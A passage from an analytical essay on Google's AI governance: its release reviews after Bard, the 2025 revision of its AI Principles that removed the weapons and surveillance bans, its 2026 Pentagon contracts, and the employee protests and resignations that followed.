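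Whether Google released Bard "too early" depends on the standard. If any product that still makes serious errors is too early, then Bard was, and so was every other chatbot of the time. A fairer standard is whether Google had fixed the dangers it already knew about. If Bard was still giving the same advice on landing planes and scuba diving by 21 March, the launch was too early even for an experiment, but Bloomberg did not report whether it was.

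### Release review since Bard

Google did more than 500 reviews against the AI Principles in 2023, the year of the launch. This was over twice as many as the year before, and most were of generative AI. The total does not show how many launches the reviewers delayed or stopped. The *Progress Update* also says that Google conducts these reviews for "all generative AI projects". This conflicts with what the two employees told Bloomberg in April, unless Google made the reviews compulsory later in the year.

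By then, Google was folding its AI reviews into its company-wide risk management system. In January 2024 it broke up the Responsible Innovation team, whose leader, Gennai, had left that role, and moved most of its members to Trust and Safety. The move may have brought the reviewers closer to the products, but it also ended the separate team that had objected to Bard.

Two embarrassing failures followed that year. In February, Bard, which Google had just renamed Gemini, generated images of Nazi-era German soldiers as people of colour, and Google suspended its ability to generate images of people. The company explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. A safeguard against bias had caused the fault, and better testing should have caught it.

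In May, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries placed above search results, advised people to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks. Google limited the feature and made more than a dozen technical changes. Krawczyk's defence that "Bard is not search" did not apply to AI Overviews, because they were part of search. Google had made accuracy in search a priority in its slides of January 2023.

Google was also late to publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time. Model cards are short public safety documents that describe an AI model's purpose, testing and known faults, and in the essay the signatories take credit for pioneering them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its card about three weeks later. It explained the delay by calling the release experimental, much as it had with Bard. The delay was short, but people were already using the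 model, and a model card is most useful to them before they start.

The current process has a clearer structure. According to the *Progress Report* of February 2026, a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, while experts and several other forums review the applications that Google builds on the models. An AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, advises on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence. Google does not mention the Responsible Innovation team or the Advanced Technology Review Council in its description of these forums.

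Outsiders can also see more of Google's review process than in 2023, when they learned about Bard's risk evaluation only because employees talked to reporters. For its Gemini 3 model, Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access, had independent evaluators such as Apollo Research assess the model, and published a report on why it considered the model safe to release. Google still makes the final decision itself, and its account of the Launch Review forum includes no figures on how often the forum has refused or postponed a release.

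## How the 2025 Principles reuse the essay and drop the prohibitions

Google reviews its AI products against its AI Principles, so a change to the Principles changes what reviewers can object to. On 4 February 2025, Manyika and Hassabis announced a new version in *Responsible AI*, a Google blog post that also introduced the company's yearly report on AI safety. Google left the 2018 prohibitions out of the 2025 Principles and took much of the new wording from the essay, which both men had signed two years earlier.

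### Wording taken from the essay

Manyika and Hassabis open the post by recalling the "vision for advancing AI" that Google had published two years earlier. They don't name the document, but the date and description fit the essay. The 2025 Principles are better evidence of the connection, because they share several phrases with the essay that don't appear in the 2018 version.

| | Google, 2018 | Manyika and colleagues, 2023 | Google, 2025 |
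|---|---|---|---|
| Google's mission | Not mentioned | AI work is "grounded in our founding mission" | AI work is "grounded in our founding mission" |
| Where AI can help | "a wide range of fields" | "almost every field of human endeavor" | "almost every field of human endeavor" |
| Why AI needs care | It can "raise important challenges" | It is "a still-emerging technology" with "complexities and risks" | It is "a still-emerging transformative technology" with "complexities and risks" |
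| Main themes | Seven objectives and four prohibitions | Developing AI "boldly and responsibly", as "a collective effort" | Bold innovation; responsible development and deployment; collaborative progress |

The 2025 Principles repeat the essay's sentence about Google's mission but omit the commitment that follows it, to improve as many people's lives as possible. The essay and Manyika and Hassabis's post both call it "an imperative to pursue AI responsibly", which the Principles soften to "we pursue AI responsibly".

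The essay was mostly a statement of hopes and working methods, while Google had presented the 2018 Principles as standards that would govern its work. Because Google built the 2025 Principles around the essay's themes, they describe its aims at length but no longer include a list of things it won't do.

### What became of the 2018 text

The 2025 Principles keep the requirement to weigh benefits against risks almost word for word. The 2018 version required the likely benefits to "substantially exceed" the foreseeable risks, and the revision changed "exceed" to "outweigh". Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), released with the revision, describes this weighing as the core of the Principles.

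In 2018, however, a project also had to stay outside the prohibited areas, so Google ruled out weapons no matter how much good it thought they might do. The 2025 Principles allow a weapon if Google expects the benefits to be large enough.

Google used to rule out any technology whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. These now appear in a bullet point about oversight, where Google promises oversight and checks meant to keep its AI in line with what users want, with social responsibility and with "widely accepted principles" of international law and human rights. Google doesn't specify which should take priority if the user is an army whose goals conflict with human rights. Manyika and Hassabis were firmer in the blog post, writing that Google's work would "stay consistent with" international law and human rights, but the post is not part of the Principles.

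The bans on weapons and surveillance are gone, and neither word appears in the 2025 text. Google also dropped some smaller promises. In 2018 it said it would give people "relevant explanations, and appeal" and an opportunity for "notice and consent" over their data. The 2025 version keeps feedback, privacy and the avoidance of unfair bias, and adds respect for intellectual property, but does not mention appeal or consent.

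The essay's claim that Google puts safety "above business considerations" has no counterpart in the 2018 or 2025 Principles. The essay's PDF links to Pichai's 2018 announcement and to Google's page for the Principles. Love, Solon and Alba (2025) reported in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* that the passage on "AI applications we will not pursue" was no longer visible on that page. Anyone who follows the link to see which principles the signatories were praising will therefore probably find the revised text. Google has edited the PDF since revising the Principles but did not change the sentence about business considerations.

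### Google's reasons and the critics' objections

In their post, Manyika and Hassabis gave reasons for revising the Principles as a whole but did not mention the bans that Google had dropped. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred the agency to the post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

One was that AI has become a general-purpose technology, which billions of people use and countless organisations build on. This is true, and it means Google can't foresee every use of its models. But Google had already dealt with this problem in the 2018 Principles, where it said it would consider whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or a custom one, and limited the weapons ban to technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was injury.

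Google also pointed to common standards. The G7, the International Organization for Standardization and several democracies have published frameworks for safe AI, and the company now bases its yearly report on one from the US standards agency, NIST. Such frameworks help a company find and reduce risks, but they can't replace a ban, because a company can build a weapon and still manage its risks carefully.

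The geopolitical argument is more relevant. Manyika and Hassabis wrote that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should build AI that "supports national security". Anyone who expects authoritarian states to arm themselves with AI has a serious reason to oppose a blanket ban on AI weapons.

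It is a much weaker reason for dropping the surveillance ban, which covered only surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google had also said in 2018 that it would keep working with the military in many areas, including cybersecurity and training. Manyika and Hassabis would have had a stronger case if they had named valuable work that the prohibitions prevented.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, objected the next day. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), EPIC complained that Google had replaced its commitments with "vague language" and urged the company to "prioritize preventing harm over profit". Google's leaders had written in the essay that the Principles already did this.

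Margaret Mitchell, the former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, told Love and colleagues that Google "will probably now work on deploying technology directly that can kill people". The new text permits that, but it isn't evidence that Google plans to do it.

*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, as saying he was "very disappointed". Hinton speculated that the company feared the Trump administration would treat it badly if it refused to make weapons, but stressed that he had no inside information. Google revised the Principles weeks after Pichai attended Trump's inauguration, which fits Hinton's explanation but is weak evidence for it.

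### Whether the essay allowed for the revision

It did, if one goes by the clause on updating, which exempted no part of the Principles.

But the five also vouched for the Principles' purpose. If Google really puts safety and the avoidance of harm above business, it should drop a safeguard only when the safeguard has proved useless or harmful. The clause on updating supports this by tying updates to what Google learns and to "specific issues" that arise. Manyika and Hassabis wrote in 2025 that experience had deepened Google's understanding of AI's potential and risks, but they cited nothing Google had learnt about weapons or surveillance.

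It is hard to say how much commercial motives influenced the revision. Turner recalls that the 2018 Principles led Google to drop a bid for a $10 billion contract that year. No public document shows that Google revised them to win such contracts, and the men who announced the change may well have believed their geopolitical argument.

The revision broke no rule in the essay, but it made the essay much less reassuring. Google had also used the Principles to reassure its own staff. In 2024, after DeepMind employees protested in a letter about military contracts, a spokesperson told TIME that "we comply with our AI Principles", which still included the bans. Google could truthfully say the same today, but the statement would rule out much less.

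### Google's agreements with the Pentagon

In July 2025, five months after the revision, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept sued to obtain them, and Biddle (2026) described them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The planned applications range from logistics to "warfighting", which would at least have raised questions under the 2018 weapons ban.

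Early in 2026 the Pentagon began pressing AI companies to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to give up its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the government labelled it a supply-chain risk. Google agreed, and on 28 April The Information reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that the Pentagon could now use Google's models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose" (relayed in The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*). Such networks handle work including mission planning and weapons targeting, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

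The parties agreed that Google's AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons and their choice of targets, without "appropriate human oversight and control". But Google agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, and it has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that the contract was more permissive than OpenAI's, under which OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms.

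These terms come from press reports, and in September The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release Google's papers on classified work. If the reports quote the contract correctly, the limits are weak. Turner argues that "should not" is not binding. The wording also covers only domestic surveillance, not surveillance of people abroad. The phrase about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as to weapons. If it does, the Pentagon could use Google's AI to watch the whole American population, as long as the law allowed it and someone supervised the process.

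The 2018 prohibitions might not have stopped the deal. Google's Gemini models are general-purpose, so injury is not their principal purpose, and Google could have argued that it was only supplying a tool. But under the bans, Google would have had to make sure that nobody "implemented" the tool as part of a weapon, which is hard to do after agreeing to its use for any lawful purpose.

Manyika and Hassabis wrote in 2025 that Google would consider whether a project needed "bespoke research and development" or used widely available technology. Google's management later defended the deal to staff as access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms, which seems to appeal to the same distinction. Google can learn something about its own role from that distinction but little about the harm, since an army can also pick targets with a commercial model.

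On 27 April, the day before news of the agreement broke, hundreds of Google's AI researchers sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse classified work, warning that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). They argued that only a refusal could guarantee that Google would not become associated with inhumane uses. More than 560 employees had signed by the time the deal became public. In 2018, a protest by several thousand employees ended Project Maven.

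This time management told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. Current and former employees told Fortune (2026) that workers had lost much of the influence they had in 2018. In a separate report on a union vote at DeepMind, Fortune (2026) attributed the loss to layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI. One researcher hoped a union could win staff a seat in the ethics review or even on Alphabet's board.

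Google spokeswoman Jenn Crider said the company was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" that supports national security. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal*, she added that Google remained committed to the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Her statement closely matches the contract, so it has the same gaps.

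### "Nothing's changed about our principles"

Hassabis had defended the revision a year before the classified deal, in an interview that Perrigo (2025) published as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. The interviewer asked whether he had compromised, given that Google had promised when it bought DeepMind not to use its technology for military purposes, and Hassabis said no. According to the passage that Turner reproduces, he said that "we've updated things recently" because the world had become more dangerous, and then said, "Nothing's changed about our principles." He argued that the fundamental requirement had always been that the benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and that respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there".

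Hassabis was right that Google had weighed benefits against risks since 2018, and the references to law and human rights remain, in their weaker form. But the bans on weapons and surveillance applied without any such weighing, and the text he announced left them out. Turner objects that weighing each case is not a principle, because the point of a principle is to commit to limits before a tempting case arises.

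Hassabis made a better argument when he spoke to his biographer about DeepMind's failed attempt to win a semi-independent structure within Google. He said that "it's not realistic to create bright-line principles years in advance", because people will probably draw the lines in the wrong places. He had come to prefer building trust and having a say when a safety question comes up. Fixed rules do age badly, and Google could hardly have had a model like Gemini in mind when it wrote the 2018 text.

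Turner replies that a person involved in the decisions faces the same pressure as a governance board, but with less transparency and with shares and friendships to protect. He also asks what Hassabis's involvement has achieved, since the classified deal contained no binding concession to the staff who objected. That is a fair question, though outsiders can't know what Hassabis may have prevented.

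### The resignations and Google's reply

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent months trying to stop the deal. He drafted a 25-page framework with limits on targeting and on profiling people not already under investigation, and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to two senior policy staff. They never gave him an assessment. Turner left on 9 June 2026 and gave his reasons in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

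Turner was especially disappointed in Hassabis and Dean, who both signed the essay. In 2018 both had also signed a public pledge not to help make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, or to support anyone who did, and DeepMind had signed it as an organisation. Turner thinks that supplying unrestricted AI to a military that wants such weapons counts as support. Google could answer that allowing a use is not the same as helping with it, but that is harder to argue once the company has agreed to adjust its safety filters on request.

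In March, Dean publicly backed Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, which no other Google executive did, according to Turner. He has not publicly linked his departure in August to the deal.

René Mayrhofer, who had worked on Android security since 2017, also resigned in June over the military contracts. According to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’*, he recalled that Google had once been willing to cancel Pentagon work when its employees objected.

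The AI researcher Andreas Kirsch followed in early October. He told the BBC that Google's governance and oversight were not meaningful or sufficient for the safe use of AI in military and classified settings, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left DeepMind on 20 October. She had joined to work on routing power through electricity grids, and had been on leave since Google signed the agreement. Biddle (2026) interviewed her for *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* and quoted her farewell letter, in which she wrote that she no longer believed "our technology will have a net positive impact on society". She had in effect applied the test that Google calls the core of its Principles and reached the opposite conclusion from Google's.

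According to EconoTimes, Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and its AI Principles, and that employees have channels for raising concerns. There is some evidence that these reviews can affect its decisions. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, after its entry had been selected. Google officially blamed a lack of "resourcing", but Turner cites records seen by Bloomberg that show the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review.

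Reviewers could easily see what the drones were for, but they can't easily see what Gemini will be used for on a classified network. The Pentagon may find new uses for it long after the review and has no reason to tell Google about them.
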